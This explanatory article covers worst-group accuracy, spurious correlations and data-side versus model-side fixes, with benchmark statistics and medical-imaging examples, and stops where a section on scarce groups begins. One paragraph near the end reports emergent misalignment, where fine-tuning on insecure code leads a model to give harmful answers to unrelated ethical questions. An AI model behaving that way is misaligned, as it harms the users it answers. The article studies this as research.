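# Changing the training data or changing the model to improve worst-group accuracy

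## Worst-group accuracy, and the difference between changing the data and changing the model

Worst-group accuracy is a classifier's accuracy on the group of examples where it does worst. A classifier is a program that gives each input one label from a fixed set, such as "toxic" or "not toxic" for a comment. Developers usually judge a classifier by its average accuracy, the share of all test examples it labels correctly. Average accuracy can be high even when the classifier mislabels almost every example in a small group. To improve worst-group accuracy, some researchers change the training data, while others change how the classifier learns or adjust its parameters after training.

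Toxicity filters are a standard example. *Just Train Twice* (Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues, 2021) describes training data in which toxicity is correlated with mentions of certain races or religions. A classifier trained on such data learns to associate the mentions themselves with toxicity, and then does badly on harmless comments that mention those groups.

### Groups and the loss of the worst one

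Each example has an input $x$, such as an image or a text, and a label $y$, the answer that the classifier should give. It also has an attribute $a$, another property that the dataset may or may not record. A group consists of all the examples with the same label and attribute. If the label is hair colour (blond or not) and the attribute is gender, there are four groups: blond women, blond men, non-blond women and non-blond men.

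An attribute is spurious when it correlates with the label in the training data but does not determine it. The core feature is the part of the input that determines the label in every group, such as the hair when the label is hair colour.

Training adjusts the classifier's internal numbers, its weights, which the formulas below write together as $\theta$. It does so to reduce a loss $\ell(\theta;(x,y))$, a number that is small when the classifier gives the right label with confidence and large when it gives a wrong one. Standard training, also known as empirical risk minimization (ERM), minimizes the average loss over all $n$ training examples:

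$$\hat\theta_{\text{ERM}} = \arg\min_\theta \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(\theta;(x_i,y_i)).$$

The sum above weights every example equally, so it weights each group by its group share, the fraction of the training set that comes from that group. For example, a group with a 1% share gets 1% of the weight. If $p_g$ is the share of group $g$ and $L_g$ is its average loss, the sum equals $\sum_g p_g L_g$.

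Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, set a different goal, the maximum expected loss over groups:

$$\mathcal{R}(\theta) = \max_{g \in \mathcal{G}} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P_g}\big[\ell(\theta;(x,y))\big],$$

where $\mathcal{G}$ is the set of groups and $P_g$ the distribution of examples within group $g$. They get there by supposing that, once the model is in use, the groups could turn up in any proportions at all. The expected loss on a mix with shares $q_g$ is a weighted average of the group losses, and a weighted average can't exceed its largest term. So the worst possible mix consists entirely of the worst group, and a model with a low $\mathcal{R}(\theta)$ has a low loss on every mix of the same groups. It has no such guarantee for a group that nobody listed.

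If the loss is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one, the formula gives the worst-group error. One minus that error is the worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy on any group. A classifier that scores 90% on one group and 99% on another has a worst-group accuracy of 90%, and lowering the 99% to 90% would not improve it. For this reason, Liu and colleagues distinguish worst-group accuracy from fairness research that tries to equalize the loss across groups.

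### Why the average hides the failure

CelebA is a dataset of celebrity photographs, and the usual task is to tell blond hair from other hair. Its training set has 162,770 images, of which 1,387 show blond men. A classifier that mislabeled all of those men and labeled everyone else correctly would have an average accuracy of 99.1% but a worst-group accuracy of 0%.

Real classifiers show the same pattern in a less extreme form. Sagawa and colleagues trained widely used image and text neural networks in the standard way. On CelebA, average accuracy was 94.8% and worst-group accuracy was 41.1%. The corresponding figures were 97.3% and 60.0% on Waterbirds, a set of bird pictures, and 82.5% and 65.7% on MultiNLI, a set of sentence pairs. On the training examples themselves, even the worst group reached at least 99.9%, so nobody watching training accuracy would have noticed a problem. The gap has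 persisted since then. *Fisher-Glass Learning* (2026) reports a Waterbirds model that correctly labels 97.3% of landbirds on land but 56.5% of waterbirds on land.

Worst-group accuracy is a noisy measure because small groups are small in the test set too. CelebA's test set has only 180 blond men, so one photograph changes that group's accuracy by more than half a percentage point. At a true accuracy of 85%, the standard error from chance alone is about 2.7 points. A two-point lead of one method over another on CelebA therefore means very little unless it holds up over many runs, and even then every run is tested on the same 180 photographs.

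### The four usual benchmarks

Most of the evidence in this field comes from four datasets. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (Hill, LaBonte and colleagues, 2025) lists the training counts below. The last column applies the blond-men calculation to each dataset, giving the average accuracy of a classifier that is wrong on every example in the smallest group and right on all the others.

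| Benchmark | Label | Training examples by attribute | Average with smallest group all wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | not blond | women 71,629; men 66,874 | 99.1% |
| | blond | women 22,880; men 1,387 | |
| Waterbirds | landbird | on land 3,498; on water 184 | 98.8% |
| | waterbird | on land 56; on water 1,057 | |
| MultiNLI | contradiction | no negation 57,498; negation 11,158 | 99.3% |
| | entailment | no negation 67,376; negation 1,521 | |
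| | neutral | no negation 66,630; negation 1,992 | |
| CivilComments | non-toxic | no identity 148,186; identity 90,337 | 95.3% |
| | toxic | no identity 12,731; identity 17,784 | |

In CelebA the spurious attribute is gender. About 24% of the women in the training set are blond, compared with 2% of the men, so a male face is strong evidence against blond hair.

Sagawa and colleagues made Waterbirds by pasting birds cut from one collection of photographs onto backgrounds from another. In the training set, 95% of each kind of bird appears on its matching background. In the validation set (the held-out examples that developers use to choose settings) and the test set, each kind is split evenly between the two backgrounds. Because this mix differs from the training set's, Sagawa and colleagues calculate average test accuracy by weighting each group's accuracy by its share of the training set.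 The table of group counts in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues, 2021) swaps land and water for both birds and backgrounds, so the 56 waterbirds on land are listed as landbirds on water. The dataset also contains some wrong labels, which most papers leave in so that their results stay comparable.

The task in MultiNLI is to decide whether a second sentence follows from a first, contradicts it, or does neither. The spurious attribute is the presence of a negation word ("no", "never", "nobody" or "nothing") in the second sentence. Of the pairs with a negation word, 76% are contradictions, an artifact of how crowd workers wrote the sentences. But only about 7% of all pairs have one, so predicting contradiction from a negation word doesn't help with most of the dataset.

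CivilComments, a dataset of comments on online news articles, has two versions that are easy to confuse. The coarse version, used in the table, has one yes-or-no attribute for whether a comment mentions any of eight identities (male, female, LGBTQ, Christian, Muslim, other religion, Black, White). The other version comes from *WILDS* (2020), a collection of benchmarks for data that changes between training and use. It keeps the eight identities separate, which makes 16 groups that overlap because one comment can mention several identities. Scores from the two versions are not comparable, and the finer version can reveal failures that the coarse one averages away. In *Fisher-Glass Learning*, the lowest accuracy on CivilComments is 44.0%, for non-toxic comments that mention Black people. The coarse version would put all of these comments in a group of 90,337, the second largest in the dataset.

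The four datasets also have different problems. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Change is Hard*, sorted twelve datasets by what is wrong with their training data. They found a spurious correlation in Waterbirds and CelebA, and imbalance in MultiNLI and CivilComments. Both of the latter have too few examples with some attributes, and CivilComments also has too few toxic comments. A method that does best on Waterbirds and CelebA may not help on MultiNLI and CivilComments.

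### Changing the data or changing the model

In *Data Debiasing with Datamodels (D3M)*, Jain, Hamidieh and colleagues (2024) divide ways of improving worst-group accuracy into model interventions, which target the weights or the training procedure, and data interventions, which modify the training set. Pan, Wang and colleagues (2026) still use this division in *Guiding Data Allocation for Robust Subpopulation Generalization*. They contrast "model-side interventions" with their own study of each group's share of the training data, in which many unequal mixes do about as well as an equal one.

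Jain and colleagues prefer to change the data, for two reasons. First, the training data often causes the gap, through spurious correlations or groups with too few examples. Second, changing the data is more practical. It requires no control over training, so it also works for customers of a training service who can upload a dataset but can't change the training procedure, and it combines easily with any model intervention.

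The first reason is weaker than it looks, because a fault that came from the data isn't necessarily best fixed there. Group DRO, a training procedure that minimizes the loss of the worst group, leaves the skewed training set unchanged. In Jain and colleagues' own comparison, it reaches 90.6% on CelebA's blond-hair task, against 90.0% for their method of removing examples, though it uses more group labels. The practical reason is stronger, but it applies only to the final training run. To decide which examples to remove, their method needs gradients from already trained models, which a customer who can only upload data doesn't have. Jain and colleagues also concede that older data interventions often need group labels for the whole training set and can lower accuracy on data as skewed as the original.

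The main methods sort as follows. The last column shows where each method uses group labels, including their use to choose settings.

| Method | What it changes | Kind | Group labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subsampling of groups | discards examples until all groups are the same size | data | training, validation |
| Removal by data attribution | drops the examples that it estimates do most harm to weak groups | data | validation |
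| Reweighting of groups by sampling | draws examples of small groups more often | borderline | training, validation |
| Reweighting of groups by loss | multiplies the loss on small groups | borderline | training, validation |
| Just Train Twice | repeats the examples that a first model got wrong | borderline | validation |
| Last-layer retraining on balanced data | refits the final layer on held-out examples | model, with balanced data | validation |
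| Group DRO | minimizes the loss of the worst group | model | training, validation |

The two kinds of reweighting show best why the line blurs. Suppose group $g$ has share $p_g$ in the training set and one would like it to count as if its share were $q_g$. Weighting the loss means multiplying the loss of each of its examples by $q_g/p_g$. The expected loss of a randomly drawn example is then

$$\sum_g p_g \cdot \frac{q_g}{p_g}\, L_g = \sum_g q_g L_g.$$

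The alternative is to leave the loss alone and draw from group $g$ with probability $q_g$, which gives an expected loss of $\sum_g q_g L_g$. Reweighting the loss gives the same expected loss and the same expected gradient, the direction in which training moves the weights. Yet reweighting looks like a change to the training procedure, while resampling looks like a change to the data.

Sampling and loss weighting give the same gradient only on average. An, Ying and Zhu (2020), in *Why resampling outperforms reweighting for correcting sampling bias with stochastic gradients*, point out that training takes small random steps, so the variance of the gradients matters as well as their mean. Group $g$ enters the variance with a factor of $q_g$ under sampling and $q_g^2/p_g$ under loss weighting, which is larger by a factor of $q_g/p_g$. For the blond men of CelebA, whose share is raised from $p_g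 = 0.85\%$ to $q_g = 25\%$, that ratio is about 29. Under loss weighting, they appear rarely, and each appearance causes a very large update to the model's parameters.

An and colleagues work this through on a toy problem with two groups, which make up 40% and 60% of the population but 90% and 10% of the sample. Training can settle at either of two points, and the better one belongs to the undersampled group. By their formulas, with a step size of 0.5, each step multiplies the expected squared distance from the better point by 0.55 with resampling, so training moves closer to that point on average. With loss weighting the factor is 1.30, and in their simulation the model moved to the worse point.

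It is less clear how far this carries over to large networks. In *The Group Robustness is in the Details*, LaBonte, Hill and colleagues (2024) balanced the classes of three of these benchmarks in both ways and found that the two behaved much alike during training. (They used a different optimizer from the plain one in the toy problem, so the results need not conflict.) Subsampling did behave differently. *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* (2020) defines it for groups as taking a random subset of each group, as large as the smallest group. All weights are equal on the resulting set, so standard training already minimizes the reweighted loss. But the smallest of the four groups in Waterbirds has 56 images, so subsampling keeps only 224 of the 4,795 images. Reweighting keeps all 4,795 but relies heavily on the same 56 throughout training.

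Confusingly, papers use different terms for the same methods. LaBonte and colleagues use "subsetting" for what Idrissi and colleagues call "subsampling" and other papers call "downsampling". They also use "upsampling" for what Idrissi and colleagues treat as a form of reweighting.

Just Train Twice can be seen as changing either the model or the data. Liu and colleagues write the method as a weighted loss, but their algorithm builds an enlarged dataset, in which each example that the first model got wrong appears several times, and then runs standard training on it. Last-layer retraining also fits both categories. It keeps a trained network's features and refits only the final linear layer on held-out data. This changes the model's weights, and Jain and colleagues cite it as a model intervention. But Hill and colleagues found that the gains come mainly from the held-out data having a better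 balance of groups. When the held-out data had the same balance as the training set, retraining did not improve on standard training. Pan and colleagues accordingly classify it with resampling, under methods based on balance.

Jain and colleagues' practical reason suggests that, in such cases, we should count an intervention as a change to the data if it can produce a dataset that someone else could train on in the ordinary way. Subsampling, removal and Just Train Twice as published all meet this test. Loss weights do too, if they are approximated by duplicating examples. Group DRO does not, because its group weights change during training. Last-layer retraining also fails because it needs access to the network's features, even if most of its benefit comes from balancing the data.

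### Who knows the groups

All of this assumes that examples have group labels, which are annotations of the group each example belongs to. These labels cost money. For the toxicity task, annotators would have to mark every identity that each comment mentions. LaBonte and colleagues also cite privacy and fairness as reasons a developer may not have group labels. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) treats them as rarely available in practice, so it tests each method twice, once with true group labels and once with labels inferred by an automatic tool.

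Jain and colleagues distinguish three settings. With full information, the developer has group labels for both the training and validation sets. With partial information, the developer has group labels only for the validation set, which is usually much smaller (19,867 images in CelebA). With no information, the developer has no group labels.

Having group labels for the validation data alone helps a great deal, because a developer can use them to pick the settings and stopping point that suit the worst group. Idrissi and colleagues measured what happens when these are picked by average validation accuracy instead. Over the four benchmarks, standard training lost 15.6 points of worst-group accuracy. Group subsampling lost the least, at 10.4 points, and class subsampling lost 24.4. Tuning also affects baselines. Standard training scores 41.1% on CelebA's worst group in Sagawa and colleagues'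 first experiment, but 79.7% in the work of Idrissi and colleagues, who tried 50 combinations of settings and chose the best by validation worst-group accuracy. If a paper compares a carefully tuned new method with the lower figure, the difference partly reflects the tuning. When no group labels exist, Yang and colleagues found that choosing by the accuracy of the worst class, which needs only the ordinary labels, works surprisingly well.

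Without information about the groups, the problem has no solution in general, because the mistakes of any classifier that makes at least one could themselves be a group, and its accuracy on that group is zero. For example, a classifier that is right on 9,900 of 10,000 test examples has a worst-group accuracy of 0% if the other 100 are the group that matters, and without group labels we can't rule that out.

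The groups people care about are defined by recognizable features, such as backgrounds or genders, rather than by the classifier's own errors. But Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022), in *ZIN*, prove that inputs and labels alone do not reveal which features are core and which are spurious. Their example has two yes-or-no features and a yes-or-no label. The first feature matches the label in 75% of cases and the second in 85%, and the two are independent given the label. The data come in equal parts from two sources, but nobody recorded which example came from which. In one possible world, the first feature is core and matches 75% of the time in both sources, while the second is spurious and matches 80% of the time in one source and 90% in the other. In another, the second feature is core and matches 85% of the time in both sources, while the first is spurious and matches 80% of the time in one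 and 70% in the other. The pooled data are identical in the two worlds, so no algorithm that sees only the pool can tell them apart, and whichever feature it chooses is spurious in one of them.

Methods that work without group labels therefore have to rely on an outside assumption. Liu and colleagues assume that the examples a briefly trained model gets wrong come mostly from the neglected groups. A related procedure, which minimizes the average loss on the highest-loss fraction of the training set, requires a guess at the size of the smallest group. In the label-free version of their method, Jain and colleagues assume that a model's predictions on a group it handles poorly depend on different training examples from its predictions on the rest.

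Such assumptions often hold on the benchmarks, but Lin and colleagues show how a method can fail when one doesn't. They turned their two worlds into datasets of coloured handwritten digits, with the digit's shape as the core feature in the first and its colour in the second. They tested EIIL, a method that infers the missing split from the behaviour of a standard model. On the first dataset, EIIL reached 67.2% test accuracy, compared with about 75% for relying on the core feature alone. On the second, it reached only 17.8%, compared with 85% for the core feature alone and 80.1% for standard training.

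## How a spurious correlation in the data becomes errors on a small group

A classifier that ignored the bird and used only the background would label 4,555 of the 4,795 training images in Waterbirds correctly, or 95.0%. It would be wrong on the other 240, which are the 184 landbirds on water and the 56 waterbirds on land. These 240 images are the exceptions to the correlation. A model trained on them can still misclassify new exceptions, and it gets there as follows:

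1. The background matches the label in most images, so relying on it lowers the average loss. Each training step follows the average gradient, and 95% of the images push that gradient toward the background.
2. Once the model labels these images correctly, most of the remaining loss comes from the 240 exceptions.
3. A large enough model can remove that loss by memorizing the exceptions. It learns to respond to details that occur in a single image, such as one particular tangle of branches, and gives that image the right label without using the bird.
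4. A new waterbird on land has none of the memorized details. It does have a land background, so the model labels it a landbird.

Instead of memorizing the exceptions, the model could use the bird. Suppose, for illustration, that a rule based on the bird alone would get 10% of the training images wrong, because some birds are small, partly hidden or in odd poses. The model would then have to memorize about 480 images, twice as many as with a rule based on the background. If training favours solutions that need less memorization, the model will use the background. It would use the bird if the bird rule failed on fewer than 5% of the images. It would also use the bird if all four groups were the same size, because the background rule would then be wrong half the time.

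### What memorization adds

In *The Pitfalls of Memorization*, Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues (2024) tested how much memorization matters by making it impossible. In their artificial data, each input has a core feature and a spurious feature. The spurious feature matches the label 90% of the time and has a larger scale, so a model learns it faster. In some versions, each example also has its own random numbers, which a model can use to recognize it.

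Without the random numbers, the model first learned the spurious feature, but the remaining loss on the exceptions gradually shifted it to the core feature. The final model did well on new exceptions. With the random numbers, the model memorized the exceptions and its training loss fell to zero, so nothing moved it toward the core feature. Bayat and colleagues prove an extreme version of this result for a linear model. If the spurious feature is strong enough, training accuracy approaches 100% as the dataset grows, while the predicted label of a new example approaches the one its spurious attribute suggests, so in the limit the model gets every new exception wrong.

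Memorization is not always harmful. In a separate regression experiment, Bayat and colleagues added errors to the training targets and varied the scale of the example-specific numbers. At a small scale, the model learned the true curve and used those numbers only to fit the errors. At ten times that scale, it used them to fit much of the data and only partly learned the curve.

There is some evidence of the same process in real networks. Bayat and colleagues estimated how much each Waterbirds training image affects the model's prediction on that same image, which is high when the model has memorized it. The exceptions had higher scores than the other images. You, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, compared training and test accuracy for a standard image network on the same dataset:

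| Group | Training images | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 3,498 | 97.3% | 97.0% |
| Landbirds on water | 184 | 47.8% | 35.7% |
| Waterbirds on land | 56 | 69.6% | 57.0% |
| Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | 97.6% | 96.3% |

Accuracy drops by 12 to 13 points between training and test on the exceptions, and by less than 1.5 points on the other two groups. Memorization explains the drop on the exceptions. But this network also mislabeled more than half of the landbirds on water in its training data. Memorization can't explain errors on images that the network failed to fit, which are most of the errors in this case.

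To find where the network stores the exceptions, You et al. also switched off up to three of its channels, the small filters that make up each layer, choosing those with the largest gradients. This changed training accuracy by up to 11.96 points on the exceptions but by at most 2.15 points on the majority groups. The contrast is less impressive in numbers of images, because 11.96 points is 22 of the 184 landbirds on water, and 2.15 points is about 23 images even in the smaller of the two majority groups. Exceptions may simply lie closer to the boundary between the two labels, so that any damage to the network flips a larger share of them. Better evidence is that changing these channels lowered training accuracy on the exceptions but left test accuracy fairly stable, as one would expect if the channels held details of particular training images.

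### The experiments on model size

If memorization causes the errors on the exceptions, a model too small to memorize should do better on them. Standard training puts little pressure on a small model to get the exceptions right, since they make up only 5% of the loss in Waterbirds. *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* therefore used a reweighted loss, in which every group counts equally. Under this loss, a model that uses only the background misclassifies examples that carry half of the total weight. To reduce its loss further, a small model has to use the bird, whereas a large one can memorize the exceptions.

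The memorization account began with an experiment in which Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues varied the size of two kinds of model. For CelebA, they trained an image network and increased its width from 1 to 96. For Waterbirds, they passed features from a fixed, pretrained network through between 1 and 10,000 random projections and trained only a linear classifier on the result.

On CelebA, the smallest network had a worst-group error of 12.4% in training and 25.6% in testing. As the width increased, the training error fell to zero, but the worst-group test error rose to more than 60%. On Waterbirds, the best model used 90 projections and had a worst-group error of 17.7% in training and 26.6% in testing. Models large enough to fit every training image had a worst-group test error of at least 42.4%. Average test error fell on both datasets as the models grew, so a developer who looked only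 at the average would have chosen a large model.

When Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues repeated the experiment with standard training, worst-group error was high at every model size, staying above 50% on CelebA and around 44% on Waterbirds. Reweighting therefore helps small models, but the benefit disappears once a model can memorize the training data. Consistent with this, a strong penalty on large weights, which prevents a large model from fitting every training example, substantially lowered worst-group error under the reweighted loss but not under standard training.

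Real datasets differ in too many ways to show which of their properties cause the harm, so the same researchers built a simulation with two controls. The majority fraction is the share of examples in which the spurious attribute matches the label. The spurious-to-core information ratio compares how clearly the two kinds of feature indicate their attributes. Each input has 100 core numbers, which equal the label (1 or −1) plus noise of variance $\sigma^2_{\text{core}}$, and 100 spurious numbers, which equal the spurious attribute plus noise of variance $\sigma^2_{\text{spu}}$. The ratio is

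$$r = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{core}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{spu}}}.$$

The default settings (3,000 training examples, a majority fraction of 90% and a ratio of 100) reproduced the pattern from the image datasets. The lowest worst-group error was 28.5%, from a small model, and the error of very large models levelled off at around 55%.

We can check the memorization account against these settings. The average of the 100 core numbers estimates the label with a noise variance of 1, so it has the wrong sign in about 16% of cases. Using the core features therefore leaves about 476 of the 3,000 examples to memorize. The average of the spurious numbers almost never has the wrong sign, so using them leaves only the 300 exceptions. If the groups were equal in size, the spurious features would leave 1,500 examples and the core features would still leave about 476, so the model should use the core features.

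Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues found that when the groups were balanced, increasing model size no longer raised worst-group error, and large models had a lower worst-group error than all the small ones. Increasing size also stopped hurting when the ratio of spurious to core information was low enough, or when pure noise replaced the spurious features. Raising the ratio made large models worse but barely affected small ones, while raising the majority fraction made both worse.

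### Why less memorization wins

The argument from counting examples holds only if training favors models that memorize fewer of them. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues prove that it does in a simpler, linear setting. Each input has one core number, one spurious number and $N$ noise numbers. The noise numbers are scaled so that the squared length of the noise part is about $\sigma^2$, however large $N$ is.

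When $N$ is very large, the noise parts of different examples are almost at right angles to each other. In this setting, memorizing an example means adding a multiple $\alpha$ of its noise to the model's weights, which changes the output for that example by about $\alpha\sigma^2$ and hardly affects any other output. Changing one output by an amount $c$ requires $\alpha = c/\sigma^2$, which adds $\alpha^2\sigma^2 = c^2/\sigma^2$ to the squared length of the weights. Each memorized example adds a similar amount.

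Many sets of weights fit the training data perfectly. When the penalty on weights shrinks toward zero, logistic regression, the standard linear classifier, picks the shortest set that classifies every training example with some fixed margin. It picks the same one whether or not the loss is reweighted, which is why reweighting stops working in this setting. The remaining question is whether the shortest solution uses the spurious feature or the core feature. With $n$ training examples, of which $n_{\min}$ are exceptions, and positive constants $\gamma_1$, $\gamma_2$ and $\gamma_3$, the proof gives two bounds:

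$$\|w_{\text{spurious}}\|^2 \le \gamma_1^2 + \frac{\gamma_2\, n_{\min}}{\sigma^2}, \qquad \|w_{\text{core}}\|^2 \ge \frac{\gamma_3\, n}{\sigma^2}.$$

A model that uses the nearly noiseless spurious feature has to memorize only the exceptions, while a model that uses the noisy core feature has to memorize a constant fraction of all the examples. When exceptions are rare enough, the solution that uses the spurious feature is shorter. The full theorem, which also covers models that mix the two features, shows that a sufficiently large model has a worst-group error of at least two thirds. A model without the noise numbers, trained with the reweighted loss on unlimited data, can keep that error below one quarter.

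The theorem's conditions are far from those in the benchmarks. It requires a majority fraction of at least 2,000/2,001, or about 99.95%, and at least 100 exceptions, which together imply more than 200,000 training examples. The majority fraction in Waterbirds is 95%. The theorem therefore proves that the mechanism exists but does not predict how strong it will be on a particular dataset.

The number of memorized examples also doesn't always predict the length of the weights. Idrissi and colleagues built a related toy problem in which the spurious feature gives the wrong label on 10% of examples and the core feature almost never does, so a model that used the core feature would have almost nothing to memorize. Standard training still produced a model that used the spurious feature and memorized the exceptions. This happened because the spurious feature is four times as large as the core feature,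 and there are 1,200 noise features at 20 times its scale. By a rough calculation, relying on the core feature adds about 1 to the squared length of the weights, relying on the spurious feature adds about 1/16, and memorizing an exception adds about 0.0004.

Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues acknowledge this limit. They assume that the spurious feature is less noisy than the core feature, but a model may also neglect an accurate core feature because using it requires a more complex function. This preference for simple features is one of several tendencies in the model itself that would have to be measured separately from the correlation in the data.

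### Why the average loss rewards the spurious feature

Small models also fail on the small group under standard training, but for a different reason. Using the spurious attribute lowers their average loss as long as the data keep the same mix of groups.

In CelebA, labelling every woman blond and every man not blond would be right for only 55% of the training images, compared with 85% for labelling everyone not blond. But gender still changes the odds of blond hair, which are about 0.32 to 1 for women and about 0.02 to 1 for men, a factor of 15. Suppose the hair in a poorly lit photograph would look that way ten times as often for blond people as for others. The probability that the person is blond is then 76% for a woman and 17% for a man. A classifier that labels the woman blond and the man not blond is making the best guess for this dataset, but it will miss blond men whenever their hair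 is hard to see.

Bombari and Mondelli (2025), in *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, prove a general version of this trade-off for linear regression. They split each input into a core part $c$ and a spurious part $s$. To measure how much a trained model $f$ relies on $s$, they replace the core part with an unrelated one, $\tilde c$, and calculate how the output varies with the original label:

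$$\mathcal{C} = \operatorname{Cov}\big(f(\tilde c, s),\, y\big).$$

For example, we can take a picture of a boat on blue water and replace the boat with a truck. If the output still leans toward "boat", the model must be using the background, and $\mathcal{C}$ is positive. If the model ignores the background, $\mathcal{C}$ is zero.

Bombari and Mondelli vary the strength of a penalty on the squared size of the weights, which developers use to limit overfitting. With no penalty and more examples than input dimensions, $\mathcal{C}$ is zero on average. As the penalty increases from zero, the test loss falls at first and $\mathcal{C}$ rises. If two features always agree, giving each a weight of one half produces the same output as giving one a weight of 1, but with half the squared size. The penalty therefore moves some weight from the core part to whatever correlates with it. Bombari and Mondelli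 prove that, given enough data and a standardized core part, the penalty with the lowest test loss lies in a range where $\mathcal{C}$ is positive and still rising with the penalty. Reducing the penalty from there would make the model rely less on the background but would raise the test loss.

The test loss here is an average over data with the same correlation as the training set. Tuning a model well for average loss therefore leaves some reliance on the spurious feature, and better tuning won't remove it. The result covers only linear models with Gaussian inputs, but a second theorem extends part of it. A model with many more random nonlinear features than training examples behaves like a linear model with a penalty, so large models can rely on the spurious feature even if nobody adds a penalty.

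This is compatible with the earlier finding that a strong penalty helps large models on their worst group. That finding was for the reweighted loss, where the penalty keeps the model from memorizing examples that already count heavily. Bombari and Mondelli study standard training, in which the exceptions already count for little.

### Chest drains and added hospitals

Waterbirds is artificial, but medical images contain similar correlations by accident. In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) examined a network that detects 14 conditions in chest X-rays. One is pneumothorax, in which air leaks into the space around a lung and can make the lung collapse. Doctors often treat it with a chest drain, a tube that shows up clearly on an X-ray. A radiologist who reviewed the network's mistakes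 noticed that many of the pneumothorax cases it missed had no drain.

The radiologist then labelled the test images for drains and found one in 80% of the pneumothorax cases. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues measured performance by the AUC, the probability that the network gives a randomly chosen image with the condition a higher score than one without it. The AUC was 0.94 for cases with a drain, 0.77 for cases without one, and 0.87 overall. The lower AUC for cases without a drain matters because a patient with a drain is already receiving treatment, while an untreated pneumothorax can be fatal.

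In hidden stratification, a label covers several distinct kinds of case, nobody has recorded which is which, and the model performs poorly on one of them. A spurious correlation is only one possible cause. In a dataset of bone and joint X-rays, the network did worst on degenerative joint disease, which made up 43% of the abnormal cases but which the original labels often missed. More images with the same faulty labels would not necessarily have helped.

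Ordinary testing often misses such problems. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* points out that validation and test sets often contain the same spurious correlation as the training set, so average accuracy stays high until the model is used elsewhere.

Collecting data from more places, an obvious remedy, can create a new correlation. Compton, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *When More is Less*, combined chest X-ray datasets from four hospital sources in pairs. For each of nine labels, they compared a network trained on one source with one trained on two, and tested both networks on both sources. The four groups in each comparison were the images with and without the condition from each source. Adding the second source lowered worst-group accuracy in 47 of 108 comparisons (43%), even though it made the training data more like the test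 data.

This can happen because conditions are more common in some datasets than in others. Pneumonia appears in 6.82% of the 243,000 images in one dataset, MIMIC, and in 1.31% of the 113,000 images in another, NIH. Combining them gives a training set in which about 92% of the pneumonia cases come from MIMIC, and the odds of pneumonia are 5.5 times as high for a MIMIC image as for an NIH image. An image's source therefore helps predict pneumonia in the combined data, though not within either dataset alone, and a network can easily learn to detect it. Compton and colleagues trained a network to tell MIMIC and one other source from the remaining two, and it was right 99.6% of the time from a patch of 8 by 8 pixels.

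If a network uses this clue, its accuracy should rise on the groups where the clue is right (MIMIC images with pneumonia and NIH images without it) and fall on the other two. Compton and colleagues found this pattern in 37 of the 47 comparisons where worst-group accuracy fell. The fall was generally larger when the condition was rarer in the added source than in the original one. When they kept the training set the same size, so that the second source added variety but no extra images, worst-group accuracy fell in 51% of comparisons, up from 43%.

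They then discarded images until each condition was equally common in both sources. In the 47 harmful cases, this improved on the unbalanced combination 45 times, but it beat training on a single source in only 33 of these. So the correlation was probably a large part of the problem, but not all of it. Many of the networks also performed poorly to begin with. For pneumonia, the median worst-group accuracy was only 16%. Compton and colleagues did not use worst-group accuracy to decide when to stop training. Doing so might have changed some of the results.

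In *Photoacoustic device fingerprints induce bias in deep learning models*, Bender, Knopp and colleagues (2026) directly controlled the strength of the correlation. Photoacoustic imaging uses laser pulses and ultrasound to map blood and oxygen in tissue. They had images taken on two devices of the same model, from patients with and without peripheral artery disease, a narrowing of the arteries in the limbs. Even after they corrected the visible differences between the devices, a network could identify the device perfectly from an image.

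One study trained disease classifiers on datasets in which the correlation between device and disease ranged from none to complete. With no correlation, the classifiers worked about equally well on both devices. As the correlation grew, so did the difference in performance between devices, until the classifiers labelled everyone on one device ill and everyone on the other healthy. When the correlation is complete, the training data contain no exceptions, so a classifier that relies on the device has nothing to memorize and no loss pushing it to rely on signs of the disease instead.

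### Surnames and facts in language models

Language models learn similar associations from text. In *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025) wrote profiles of 20,000 invented people, with six facts about each, such as a birth city and an employer. A person's surname determined a fact with probability $\rho$, and otherwise the fact was random. Wang and colleagues trained models of 100 million to 1 billion parameters on some of the profiles, and trained them to answer "I don't know" about people they had never encountered.

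As $\rho$ increased, the models recalled fewer facts about the people they had trained on, and they more often answered questions about strangers instead of declining. Larger models did no better. Unlike bird classification, this task requires the models to memorize. When a surname usually gives the right answer, the models seem to rely on it instead of memorizing the person.

Nobody can set $\rho$ outside the laboratory, so Wang and colleagues estimated it from how often the people, places and things in a question and its answer appear in the same Wikipedia articles. They tested GPT-5 and three open models on short factual questions. The models' wrong answers had higher stated confidence and varied less between repeated attempts when this overlap was greater. This fits the surname experiment, but the overlap is only a rough proxy for a spurious correlation, and questions with a large overlap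 may differ in other ways.

*Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (2026) applies the same idea to a model's general behaviour. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller dataset for a particular task. Earlier researchers had found that fine-tuning a model to write insecure code can also make it give harmful answers to unrelated questions about ethics or personal matters, an effect called emergent misalignment. The paper explains this as shortcut learning. The insecure code occurs together with some broader trait in the training examples, and the gradient cannot separate the task from the trait. The errors fall on questions unlike anything in the fine-tuning data, so a developer could not find them by dividing that data into groups.

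## How too few examples of a group raise its error, and when they do not

A group can be scarce even when the data contain no spurious correlation. Suppose a hospital collects X-rays from 9,800 men and 200 women, and half of each group has pneumonia, so sex does not predict the label. If pneumonia looks somewhat different in women, the model has only 100 examples of it, and it might have learned different signs from another 100 women. Its extra errors on women come from having too little data to estimate the pattern well.

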